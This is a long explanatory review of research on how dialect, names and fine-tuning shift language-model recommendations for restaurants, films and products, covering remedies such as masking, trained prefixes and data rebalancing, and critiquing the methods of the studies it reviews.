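People can leave their name and race out of a request, but they have to write it in some variety of a language. When Kantharuban and colleagues added dialect features to requests for universities and neighbourhoods, the recommendations barely changed. A better-known study found much clearer effects of dialect, but it tested how models judge the writer of a text rather than what they recommend to that writer.

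### Jobs for the writer of a tweet

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the *matched guise* method from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and describe the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues instead gave language models tweets, some in African American English (a dialect with its own regular grammar, which many Black Americans speak) and some in standardised American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standardised version changes "be" to "am".

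The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how probable a model considered various next words. They never mentioned race. To test for bias about jobs, they used similar sentences that ended in an occupation. The score for a job $x$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the prompts with the African American English and standardised versions of tweet $i$. If a model gives "cook" a probability of 1.2% after one version and 1.0% after the other, that pair contributes log 1.2, or 0.18. A positive average links the job to African American English. There were 2,019 such pairs. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, using a slightly different formula, and combined the two sets of results.

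They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Across 84 jobs, the average score was −0.046, so a job word was typically about 4.5% less probable after African American English. This average is hard to interpret alone because unusual text might lower the probability of every job word. The ranking of the jobs is more informative, since a general drop wouldn't explain why some scored lower than others. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the lowest scores, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian had some of the highest.

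For 65 of the jobs, the researchers had survey ratings of prestige from 1 to 9. A job's score accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige, and a score one standard deviation higher went with a prestige rating about 0.4 points lower. The trend appeared in all four models in this analysis, though less clearly in GPT-3.5, which linked African American English especially strongly to music and entertainment. The researchers left out GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide its probabilities for every job.

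Hofmann and colleagues also staged mock trials with a tweet as the only evidence. The models chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standardised English. When sentencing a murderer, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of those with standardised English.

The study is good evidence that these models associated dialect with status, but it doesn't measure how much those associations affect the suggestions a user gets. The models read the tweets as an employer might read an applicant's social media posts. The writers hadn't asked for anything, and the tweets weren't about their training or experience. A careers chatbot would usually have those details, and would give its suggestions to the person whose dialect had influenced them.

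Two studies from 2026 found similar associations in newer models. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models would choose "software engineer" or "janitor" as the job of a sentence's writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and for eight of the standardised versions. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference. The sample is small, and some pairs differ only in a detail such as "trying to" and "tryna".

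In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between the dialects was larger when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. Software that ranks job applicants makes such comparisons, but a chatbot usually answers one user at a time, so the smaller gap is more relevant to recommendations.

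### What human feedback and instructions changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see whether human-feedback training, which rewards the answers people prefer, removed the bias. Only GPT-3.5 had this training. They took the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans, or with African American English, and averaged ratings of how favourable those adjectives are, on a scale from −2 to 2.

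| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, stated outright | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only a difference in dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The adjectives became much more favourable when the prompt named a race, but when dialect was the only cue, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also measured how strongly each model favoured the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 survey. With dialect alone, that score rose slightly, from 0.153 to 0.187, but this could also be due to chance.

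Eloundou and colleagues found the opposite for names, where reinforcement learning reduced harmful stereotypes several-fold. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation would fit both results. They suggest that developers know about open racism and train against it, but that common human-feedback datasets lack examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

The comparison used nine prompts, so it could have missed a moderate improvement, and it measured adjectives, not jobs. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this last problem by training Llama 3 8B themselves with three methods that learn from people's preferences. None of the three changed the overall pattern of dialect associations much, nor did training a Mistral model with one of them. Llama 3 associated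 African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standardised English with neutral ones.

Barnhart and colleagues found a strong link between African American English and low-prestige jobs in almost every model when the tweets did not match in meaning. Unmatched tweets also differ in topic, so it is unclear how much of the link comes from dialect. Hofmann and colleagues pooled matched and unmatched tweets for their main figures because they judged the results consistent overall.

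Instructing models to ignore dialect has also had mixed results. Ullasci and colleagues told models to answer "based only on the content, not on dialect or stereotypes", and had another language model score the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The gap in scores between the dialects fell from 2.03 to 0.67 in Claude Haiku but rose from 1.19 to 1.47 in Llama 3.2. The scores are rough because the judging model may itself be biased, but they give little reason to think that a line in the prompt will reliably correct dialect bias.

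### Why it is hard to keep the meaning the same

A matched pair should differ only in dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examines the 2,019 pairs of tweets and argues that researchers shouldn't use them as matched pairs. Online workers wrote the standardised versions under instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, so the pairs differ in formality as well as dialect.

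The workers were also supposed to keep all swear words except one racial slur, but over 10% of the originals contained more swearing than their standardised versions. One worker turned a tweet telling men to "die real slow" into one saying that men "are not the best at having a high pain tolerance". A model that calls the writer of the original more aggressive may be describing the text correctly. Formality could similarly affect the job results, since people may associate careful punctuation with professors regardless of dialect.

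But formality probably isn't the whole explanation. Hofmann and colleagues tested individual features, such as "finna" for something about to happen and "-in" for "-ing", and found that each triggered the stereotypes. They concluded from further tests with noisy text and other dialects that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't account for the results. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, Indian and Appalachian English produced similar but weaker biases.

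Better translators reduce, but don't eliminate, differences other than dialect between the original and rewritten texts. For the 2023 paper *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues asked four speakers of African American English to rewrite texts, including tweets, in standard English while preserving meaning and tone. The researchers dropped any text that had no equivalent. Even so, the average number of offensive words per tweet fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

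Deas and colleagues also cite research showing that Black speakers sometimes use features of the dialect to bring race into a discussion without mentioning it. In such cases, a translation that removes the dialect also removes part of the meaning. This complicates the definition of unintended bias, which assumes that a cue doesn't reflect a preference, because a user could write in a dialect partly to show who the recommendations are for.

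Other researchers use software to produce the second version. A program that applies grammatical rules leaves most of the vocabulary alone, but it may combine the rules in ways that real speakers don't. Language models write more fluently, but *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of housing decisions, warns that their text reflects what they have learned about the dialect. If the text exaggerates the dialect, a test may measure how a model reacts to a caricature.

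In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used people's real writing instead of matched text. They added a new question to the end of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The questions, about topics such as medical symptoms and salaries, had answers that shouldn't depend on who was asking. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and white users.

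The conversations came from real users, so the result is more realistic than one from rewritten tweets. But the conversations differed in topic as well as style, and someone who has just been discussing debt may get a lower salary suggestion for that reason. The result is evidence about the effect of the whole conversation history, and dialect could be a small part of that effect.

### Films and shopping

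A preliminary test of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, presented as a university poster, is closer to ordinary use because the person writing in the dialect is also the one asking for recommendations. The researcher wrote each prompt in standard English and African American English, requested 20 films for each version, and looked up their ratings on IMDb, a website where users score films out of ten. The average rating was 7.60 for the standard English prompts and 7.41 for the African American English ones. The poster gives a p-value of 0.0002 for this difference, but 0.19 points is a small gap.

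The p-value probably overstates the certainty because the test treats every rating as independent, whereas chat models often repeat the same well-known films across lists. ChatGPT also wrote the African American English prompts, so they may not resemble what speakers would type. Even if the gap is real, the films aren't necessarily worse suggestions. The poster reports early signs of a shift in genre, and some genres have lower average ratings.

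Harvey and colleagues tested a commercial product, Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus, with questions in several English dialects. They measured how useful its answers were in each dialect, not which products it favoured. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in less privileged dialects, and typing errors made the problem worse. This harm is easier to identify than a change of genre, because no user benefits from a less useful answer.

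### Restaurants in three kinds of English

In April 2026, Venkateswaran and colleagues published a more direct test of whether dialect changes recommendations. As described earlier, they gave models 200 restaurant names, half American and half Indian, and asked for the best 20. They wrote each of ten questions in Southern American English, Indian English, and Hindi mixed with English. The Southern version of one question was "Which 20 places on that list are worth stoppin' by?", and the Indian English version was about which restaurants were "worth trying out as such".

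They gave each version to a model 20 times with different names, making 600 requests per model. A model that ignored cuisine would pick ten Indian restaurants on average. The table shows the statistically significant differences from the Southern prompts in the number of Indian restaurants picked.

| Model | Code-switched prompts | Indian English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.9 more | 3.78 more |
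| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.54 more | 2.09 more |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | No significant difference | 3.08 more |
| Mistral 7B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Fewer (no figure given) | No significant difference |
| GPT-OSS 120B | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With the larger Llama model, a user who mixed Hindi into the question would see about six more Indian restaurants in a list of 20 than a user who wrote in Southern English. But recommendations shifted in the expected direction for only three of the six models, and GPT-OSS 20B picked fewer Indian restaurants when the prompt contained Hindi. Recommendations from the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, varied least overall.

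Model size didn't consistently explain the differences. The larger Llama and Mistral models were more sensitive to dialect than the smaller ones, but with GPT-OSS, only the smaller model's answers shifted. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS is better at reasoning and therefore better at recognising that the questions mean the same thing. They didn't test this, for example by varying how much reasoning a GPT-OSS model did before it answered.

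Some shifts may be acceptable personalisation, and it is unclear whether users would welcome more Indian restaurants. It is also unclear whether the models responded to a guess about the user. Many Indian restaurants have Hindi words in their names, and a Hindi sentence makes further Hindi words more probable, which could move those restaurants up the list without the model inferring anything about who is asking.

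This explanation fits the code-switched prompts best. It fits Indian English less well, because those questions contain no Hindi, yet three models still suggested more Indian restaurants in response. It doesn't fit Mistral Small 3.1 at all, because that model suggested more Indian restaurants for Indian English than for the prompts with Hindi.

### Problems with the comparison

The biggest problem is that the study has no standard English condition. The results tables label Southern dialect "American English", so a gap could come from either the Southern prompts or the code-switched ones. Suppose a model would pick 10 Indian restaurants for a question in standard English, 6 for the Southern version and 11.9 for the code-switched one. The gap between the last two would be 5.9, as it was for Llama 3.1 70B, but most of it would come from the Southern prompts steering the model towards American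 food.

There is a hint of this in the results. Given the Southern prompts, the larger Mistral and GPT-OSS models picked fewer Indian restaurants than the smaller models in the same families. Adding ten questions in standard English would be an easy way to find out which side the shift comes from.

The questions also differ in meaning. One Southern prompt refers to "down-home restaurants", while the other two versions refer to good or high-quality ones. "Down-home" suggests simple, traditional American cooking, so a model that picks American restaurants in response is following a stated preference. Another Southern prompt has a "fill-you-up meal" where the Indian English version has "a really nice meal".

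The "down-home" prompt can't explain the whole result for Llama 3.1 70B. It is one of ten questions and could add a difference of at most 20 restaurants. If the questions count equally, the other nine would still have to differ by at least 4.3 restaurants on average to produce an overall gap of 5.9. For the smaller Llama, the same calculation shows that the average gap on the other nine could be as small as 0.6, although one prompt is very unlikely to have produced the full difference of 20.

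The versions also differ in formality. The Indian English prompts are mostly polite, with phrases such as "Could you please" and "kindly suggest", while the code-switched ones include "Bro" and "vibe". A model could associate politeness with one type of restaurant and slang with another. Asking each question in a formal and an informal style within the same dialect would separate the effect of formality from that of dialect.

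### Missing replies and a figure that doesn't fit

Venkateswaran and colleagues analysed only replies with exactly 20 names. Each model family could have produced 1,200 replies about restaurants. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, which roughly indicate how many replies remained, were 1,112 for Llama, 667 for Mistral and 303 for GPT-OSS. Many Mistral replies and most GPT-OSS replies therefore seem to be missing from the analysis.

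The finding that GPT-OSS varied least may partly reflect its smaller number of replies. With fewer replies, a real difference is less likely to reach statistical significance, and the table of results includes only significant differences. The sizes of the non-significant differences, with margins of error, would help show whether GPT-OSS is actually less sensitive to dialect.

Missing replies can also distort an average. Suppose a model often listed more than 20 restaurants when it favoured Indian ones. Dropping those lists would make the model look more balanced than it was. If this happened more with one dialect than another, it could hide a difference between them or create a false one.

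One reported statistic is also inconsistent. The restaurant analysis tested whether the effect of dialect depended on which model in a family gave the answer. For Mistral, the reported result is F = 1.73 with p < 0.0001, but with 2 and 667 degrees of freedom, that F value gives a p-value of about 0.18, which isn't significant. For GPT-OSS and Llama, the reported p-values match the F values.

A misplaced decimal point could explain the mismatch, since an F value of 17.3 would fit the p-value. If the F value is right and the p-value is wrong, there is no good evidence that the two Mistral models responded differently to dialect. The figure of 3.08 extra Indian restaurants for Mistral Small 3.1 comes from a separate comparison, but the researchers ran it because they considered the first test significant. The Llama results don't depend on the F value, so they are the more reliable part of the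 study.

### Products from a supermarket

The same researchers repeated the test with products sold by Walmart. Each list had 100 products from each of seven categories, so a model with no preference would pick about three per category when choosing 20.

Llama 3.1 70B chose more sports, home, clothing and exercise products, and fewer beauty and personal care products, with code-switched prompts than with either kind of English. Every list had 20 places, so choosing more products from some categories meant choosing fewer from others. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also chose more home products with code-switched prompts. GPT-OSS again showed the fewest differences, though its smaller model chose more exercise products with Indian English and code-switched prompts than with Southern ones.

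The abstract also reports more beauty product suggestions for prompts in Indian English. In the larger Llama model, the increase was only relative to the code-switched prompts, and Indian and Southern English did not differ significantly. The tables give the direction of each significant difference but not its size, so it is unclear whether a typical shopper would notice.

These shifts are less clearly stereotypes than the restaurant ones. The researchers predicted that a model would suggest more Indian restaurants to a Hindi speaker, which is an obvious association. It is much less clear why mixing Hindi and English should lead a model to suggest more sports equipment. The results could reflect an association in the training text or only sensitivity to the wording.

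The wording of the questions also has problems. The restaurant questions refer to "that list" or "this list", but the product questions don't mention the list above them. They ask what to buy at Walmart today, and a model could reasonably answer with milk and bread, which aren't in any of the seven categories. Two of the questions also ask for "about" or "around" 20 items. An answer with 19 or 21 would have followed the request, but the researchers would have dropped it.

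### Which grammatical rules change answers

The restaurant prompts mix changes in grammar, vocabulary and tone, so we can't tell from them which of these matters. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) isolates grammar with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English one rule at a time. For example, it can turn "She is always studying" into "She always studying". Venkateswaran and colleagues also report using it for the Southern and Indian English prompts.

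Pan and colleagues applied the program to three large sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini with six dialects. The questions test knowledge and reasoning, not recommendation, but have the advantage that each has a right answer.

Three dialect rules accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. One replaces "there" with "it", as in "Is it a good restaurant near here?" for "Is there a good restaurant near here?" Another drops "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "She a doctor". The third replaces "you" with "y'all". Each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost by converting the whole question into a dialect, measured on questions where the rule applied and the model had answered the original correctly. For the American dialects, the range was 64% to 85%.

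Other rules made less difference. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, but moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three models. Two prompts in the same dialect can therefore have quite different effects, depending on which of the dialect's features they contain.

The first of the three rules can also change how a question is understood. Someone who doesn't know the dialect could read "Is it a good restaurant near here?" as a question about a particular restaurant. A model can misunderstand the question in the same way without any stereotype about the speaker.

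The overall losses in accuracy depend heavily on the counting method. The table shows how accuracy changed with Indian English on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Questions answered correctly in standard English | All converted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −18.7 points | +0.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | −8.8 points | −1.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −9.2 points | −2.7 points |

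Gemma lost nearly a fifth of its correct answers but gained at least as many on questions it had previously got wrong. It scored about 34% on four-option questions, so it was often guessing, and a change of wording can turn a right guess into a wrong one or the reverse. Counting only the originally correct answers leaves out the gains. Pan and colleagues focus on those answers because they show where a model can answer a question in standard English but fails in dialect, but the column for all questions is a better guide to how much accuracy a user loses on average.

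For recommendations, how often answers change matters more than average accuracy. There is no single correct list of restaurants, so one changed answer can't offset another, and each change gives the user a different suggestion.

Pan and colleagues caution that their results may understate the problem, citing evidence that texts written by people in African American English lower accuracy more than texts produced by Multi-VALUE. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) provides over 1,200 questions, each paired with a dialect version that people wrote by hand, but these too are problems in subjects such as mathematics and logic.

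"Y'all" is the easiest of the three rules to connect to the restaurant study. It appears in four of the ten Southern questions and in none of the Indian English or code-switched ones, so that one word could explain some of the gap. Asking those four questions again with "you" instead of "y'all" would show how much of the gap it explains.

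## What fine-tuning and masking removed

Replacing "y'all" with "you" removes one cue from one request. Researchers have tried broader remedies, mainly fine-tuning (training the model further on data for the task) and masking (blanking out cues before the model processes a request).

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the bias in their film recommenders, while Shen and colleagues found large shifts in LMRec, which they had already fine-tuned on restaurant reviews. These findings are compatible because text-scoring bias favours some titles whoever is asking, while the shifts in LMRec depend on cues in the request. Fine-tuning could remove a film recommender's preference for short titles without stopping it from suggesting different films for Keisha and Madeline.

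Zhang and colleagues tested their models with and without fine-tuning, so they could see what it changed. Shen and colleagues tested LMRec only after fine-tuning. An earlier test would have been of little use, because the untrained output layer would have picked restaurants more or less at random. Their results show that a fine-tuned recommender can respond strongly to cues, but not whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened that response.

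### Whether the association came from BERT or from the reviews

LMRec learned from the books and Wikipedia articles in BERT's original training and from the Yelp reviews. In the preprint, Shen and colleagues did not settle which source caused the shifts, but pointed out that the remedy depends on the answer. Researchers can edit the reviews if the associations come from them, but removing associations that come from BERT "may be complex".

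For the journal article, Shen and colleagues used one program to find people's names in the reviews and others to guess each person's gender and race from the name. The table shows the share of names classed as Black at each price level.

| City | Level 1 (cheapest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4.91% | 6.25% | 5.38% | 3.78% |
| Austin | 6.32% | 3.21% | 7.50% | 7.69% |
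| Boston | 2.38% | 3.52% | 6.49% | 0% |
| Columbus | 9.15% | 5.12% | 2.86% | 0% |
| Orlando | 4.74% | 5.24% | 3.36% | 3.70% |
| Portland | 4.87% | 4.11% | 3.18% | 0% |
| Toronto | 5.50% | 3.82% | 1.28% | 0% |

Shen and colleagues report that the proportion of white names generally rises with price. A simple average over the cities fits this: the Black share falls from 5.4% at price level 1 to 2.2% at level 4. But the share falls at every step only in Columbus, Portland and Toronto. In Boston, it rises over the first three levels and then drops to zero.

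In Boston, Black names were less common in reviews of the cheapest restaurants (level 1) than in reviews at the next two price levels. If LMRec had only learned which names appear at which prices, it should have been unlikely to suggest cheap restaurants for Keisha there. Yet the gap at level 1 was large in every city, including Boston.

The size of the gap doesn't match the reviews well either. If about 4.5% of all names in the reviews are Black, and 5.4% of names in reviews of cheap (level 1) restaurants are, then a Black name is about 1.2 times as likely as a white one to come from a review of a cheap restaurant. The equivalent ratio in LMRec's recommendations was about 2.3. This comparison is weaker than the one for Boston, because a ranked list can exaggerate a small difference.

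Both comparisons may rest on very few names. Boston's 2.38% matches 1 name in 42 or 2 in 84, and Austin's 7.69% at level 4 matches 1 in 13. The Boston data included over 460,000 reviews, so counts that low would mean the researchers had tallied distinct names or a sample rather than every mention. The software's race classifications add uncertainty too. If it misclassified 3% of white names as Black, those errors alone would exceed Boston's share at level 1.

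Shen and colleagues suggest that mentions of neighbourhoods, foods and cuisines also contributed, since Black-associated names got some level 4 suggestions even in cities where the table shows 0%. This is weak evidence, because LMRec always fills a list of 20, and a few expensive restaurants could rank high for almost any name. The suggestion is still plausible. If BERT already linked a name to certain neighbourhoods or dishes, and the reviews linked those to prices, neither BERT's associations nor the reviews would have produced the shift alone.

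Researchers could help separate the two by training LMRec on reviews with all the names blanked out, then putting names back into the requests. Fine-tuning could not then link "Keisha" directly to any restaurant, so a remaining price gap would point to something BERT already associated with the name.

### Blanking out names, places and relationships

Shen and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they tested a remedy adapted from earlier research. The earlier method averaged a model's internal numbers for a sentence with those for a gender-swapped copy. Their remedy is simpler and uses *masking*, which means replacing a word with the blank token from BERT's original training.

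The researchers first blanked out names in the requests, so "Can you reserve a table for Keisha?" became "Can you reserve a table for" followed by a blank. They did the same with places such as "law office" and gendered relationships such as "brother" and "girlfriend". Then they blanked out the same kinds of detail in the training reviews and retrained LMRec so that it would learn to handle the blanks.

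To see what this cost, they measured how well LMRec could identify a restaurant from a review it hadn't trained on.

| Training reviews | Test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Details left in | Details left in | Strong |
| Details left in | Details blanked out | Significantly lower |
| Details blanked out | Details blanked out | Minimal drop from the original |
| Details blanked out | Details left in | Not tested |

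The article charts these results with 90% confidence intervals. For scale, the preprint's version of LMRec, with the details left in, ranked the right restaurant in its top ten 74.2% of the time.

Shen and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to the mismatch between training and test data. The original training may have made the drop worse. The researchers had blanked out only restaurant names, so LMRec could have learned to treat every gap as a missing restaurant name. The recovery in the third row suggests that LMRec needs little information from names, places and relationships to identify a restaurant.

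Users could lose a lot when a service blanks out these details in their requests. A long review still describes the food and the service after masking, but a request like "What should I eat on my way to the ____" no longer includes the destination. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that people's restaurant searches mention a location more often than a cuisine or a restaurant's name, so blanking out every place would often remove what the user cares about most. Accuracy tests on reviews miss this loss, which tests on real requests would show.

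### Why the shift disappears but the model stays biased

Masking removes the measured shift for a simple reason. Let $m$ be the masking step and $f$ the recommender, and let $x_K$ and $x_M$ be the same request with the names Keisha and Madeline. Once the name is blank, the two requests are identical:

$$m(x_K) = m(x_M) \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(m(x_K)) = f(m(x_M))$$

Masking reduces the 1,566 requests in the name test to 18 different ones, so every name gets the same list for a given sentence. Since 43 of the 87 names are associated with Black Americans, their price percentage score is 43/87, or 0.494, at every price level. All the association scores are zero.

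This would be true of any recommender that gives identical answers to identical requests, however biased it was. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the bias disappears "by definition", and they use the masked result as a neutral line on their charts, not as an experimental finding.

A score of 0.494 also doesn't show what kinds of restaurants the model now recommends to everyone. In the earlier example, 13.9% of the restaurants suggested for Black-associated names were cheap, compared with 6.1% for white-associated names. After masking, both groups get the same percentage, but the score would be the same whether that percentage was 13.9%, 6.1% or something else. It might well be closer to 6.1%, because over 90% of the names in the reviews were white.

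Shen and colleagues acknowledge that masking requests does not remove the model's biases, so a name that gets past the masking step can still shift the recommendations. They add that some information in the training data is hard to mask, such as a cuisine closely linked to a particular group.

In the experiment, the researchers could mask every name because they had inserted the names themselves. A real service would need software to find them. If the software missed one name in ten, the average gap would shrink to about a tenth of its size, but the people whose names it missed would still get the full shift. The software might also miss names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious" and "Diamond", more often than names like "Katherine".

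Smaller clues can also remain after masking. In "my brother and his boyfriend", masking "brother" and "boyfriend" leaves "his", which still reveals that the first person mentioned is male. Masking the pronoun too would remove this clue but leave the request mostly blank.

### Prompts trained to hide a user's attributes

Masking can't remove a cue that isn't in any particular word. For example, a recommender may infer someone's gender from the films they have watched. Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023) tried in *UP5* to hide such attributes without deleting any of the input.

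Hua and colleagues worked with P5, a language model of about 110 million parameters that its developers had trained for recommendation. In their version, users and films appear as numbers, and the training data contained no genders, ages or occupations. To test whether P5 had still picked up users' gender, they first asked it directly, and its answers were no better than guessing. They then trained a separate program, called a *classifier*, to predict gender from P5's internal numbers for the user. The classifier's AUC was 74.7%, where 50% is guessing. AUC is roughly the chance that the classifier can pick out the woman from a pair of one woman and one man.

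P5 therefore contained information about gender that direct questions didn't reveal. Conventional recommenders contained even more. The same test scored 91.9% on SASRec, a widely used recommender that learns from sequences of items.

The remedy leaves P5 unchanged and puts a short *prefix* in front of every input. The prefix consists of trained numbers instead of words. Hua and colleagues trained it in competition with the classifier, which kept learning to predict the user's gender while the prefix learned to prevent this. The prefix also had to keep the recommendations accurate, so its training minimized

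$$L = L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{dis}}$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is P5's error in recommending, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the classifier's error in predicting gender, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the hiding gets. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the classifier does worse.

To measure accuracy, the researchers gave P5 a user's history and had it rank the item the user chose next against 100 random alternatives. The table shows how often P5 ranked the right item first.

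| Attribute hidden | Classifier's AUC before | AUC after | Right item first before | Right item first after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (films) | 74.7% | 54.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Age (films) | 67.4% | 52.9% | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Occupation (films) | 56.5% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Marital status (insurance) | 76.4% | 50.0% | 84.6% | 80.6% |

The prefix hid all four attributes almost completely from the classifier. Hiding gender or marital status lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points, while hiding age or occupation appeared not to lower it.

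It is harder to judge how much masking itself reduces accuracy. The prefix was trained to improve recommendations as well as to hide an attribute, which could explain why accuracy sometimes rose. A prefix trained only to improve recommendations would be a fairer baseline than P5 alone. In a version of the task without viewing histories, P5 ranked the right film first 16.4% of the time with gender hidden, but 20.2% of the time with gender, age and occupation all hidden. Hiding more should not make recommendations better, so some of these differences probably come from variation in training.

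Gender may still affect the recommendations even though the classifier failed to detect it. The classifier used only P5's internal numbers for the user's ID, but P5 also uses its internal numbers for the films. Hua and colleagues partly addressed this by training a prompt to extract the attribute from the whole input. Its score for gender fell from 70.8% to 51.8% when the protective prefix was added, but they had already found this method less effective than the classifier at detecting gender. They also didn't compare the films recommended to men and women, and the later audit by Lu and colleagues found only a weak relation between changes in a model's internal numbers and changes in its recommendation lists.

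Still, the method has a practical advantage over masking. A service could train one prefix per attribute and let users choose which attributes to hide, including several at once. The shortest prefix has about 92,000 parameters, or 0.08% of P5's total, so storing several would take little space.

### Recommenders that rely too much on the instruction

Fine-tuning can also introduce a bias. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, studied recommenders whose prompts combine a fixed instruction with a list of the user's past purchases. They blanked out parts of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed, both before and after fine-tuning.

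Before fine-tuning, the instruction and the purchases had about equal influence. Afterwards, the instruction had 4.69 times as much influence as the purchases for toys and 6.58 times as much for clothing. The first token of the recommended title also influenced the rest of the title more, while the purchases influenced it less. Wang and colleagues call this *context bias*.

The comparison used the same model before and after fine-tuning, so it is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the change. The instruction's influence also grew with two other prompts and two other models. The researchers attribute this to the instruction appearing in every training example, while any given purchase appears in only a few. The model can therefore reduce its error by learning which products are likely to follow the instruction, whoever the user is.

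To see which products benefited, they replaced the user's purchases with "N/A" and scored each title $y$ by its average log-probability per token:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid \text{instruction}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This score is close to the empty-prompt score that Sileo and colleagues used for films, except for the instruction and the division by length. Wang and colleagues sorted the products by their score into five equal groups. The top group made up about 80% of the fine-tuned model's first-choice recommendations but only about 20% of what users actually chose next. The imbalance grew as fine-tuning went on.

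In the 2021 film study, fine-tuning reduced text-scoring bias in BERT and GPT-2, but in a newer model it strengthened a preference for titles that score well without any information about the user. These results are compatible, because fine-tuning can teach a model to stop favouring whatever is common in web text while also teaching it a new set of default products.

The researchers' remedy changes how much each part of the training data counts. They group the tokens in the target titles by how easily the model can predict them without the user's purchases, then give more weight to groups with larger errors. The weight of group $g$ is

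$$Q(g) = \frac{e^{L(g)/\tau}}{\sum_{g'} e^{L(g')/\tau}}$$

where $L(g)$ is the average error for the group and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If two groups have errors of 1 and 2 and $\tau$ is 0.5, their weights are 12% and 88%. The model then has to do well on the tokens for which the instruction is little help, and for those it needs the user's history.

The method Wang and colleagues tested raised the share of cases with the right product in the top ten from 3.30% to 4.05% for toys and from 1.56% to 2.46% for clothing. It also brought the recommendations closer to what users had bought before. They measured unfairness between products, not between groups of users, and their prompts contained no cues about race or gender. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model responds more strongly to a name. It does show that fine-tuning a recommender on real purchases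 doesn't guarantee that it will rely on them.

### Changing the mix of training data

If training data can create a bias, changing the data might reduce it. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, presented at a workshop in November 2026, tested this with film recommendations. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of a recommender on different selections of the same data. They then added a user's age or gender to the prompt without changing the viewing history, and compared the recommended lists.

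Some versions used training examples balanced between age groups or between men and women. Balancing by age improved some fairness measures and largely preserved accuracy. Balancing by gender lowered accuracy without improving any gender measures. Equal numbers of examples don't remove differences in their content. If the women and men in the data watched different films, a balanced sample would still include that difference.

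Another version added training examples with information about the films. When the prompt mentioned neither age nor gender, this narrowed the accuracy gaps between age groups and between women and men. It also made women's and men's lists more similar in how closely they matched the neutral list.

These results are some reason for caution about *counterfactual data augmentation*, which Shen and colleagues mention in the preprint as an alternative to masking. This method adds copies of the training texts with the names or genders swapped. For LMRec, each restaurant would then appear equally often with Black-associated and white-associated names. This would break the direct link between a name and a restaurant, which balancing by gender does not, but it would leave indirect links through neighbourhoods or foods.

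### What could be done about dialect

Dialect is harder to mask because it affects the whole request. In "She always studying", the cue is a missing word, so there is nothing to blank out. Blanking out the Hindi in the code-switched question "Kahan milta hai tasty food?" would remove most of it, and the gaps themselves might act as a cue. A masking program that removed every name, place and relationship would have done little to reduce the shifts that Venkateswaran and colleagues found.

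A more natural remedy is to rewrite each request in standard English and pass only the new version to the recommender. If every dialect version became the same sentence, the shift would disappear for the same reason as with masking. But the rewritten requests would probably differ slightly, and Gan and Dong found that even harmless rewording can change a list considerably. Rewriting might also remove real preferences, such as the wish for a "down-home" restaurant.

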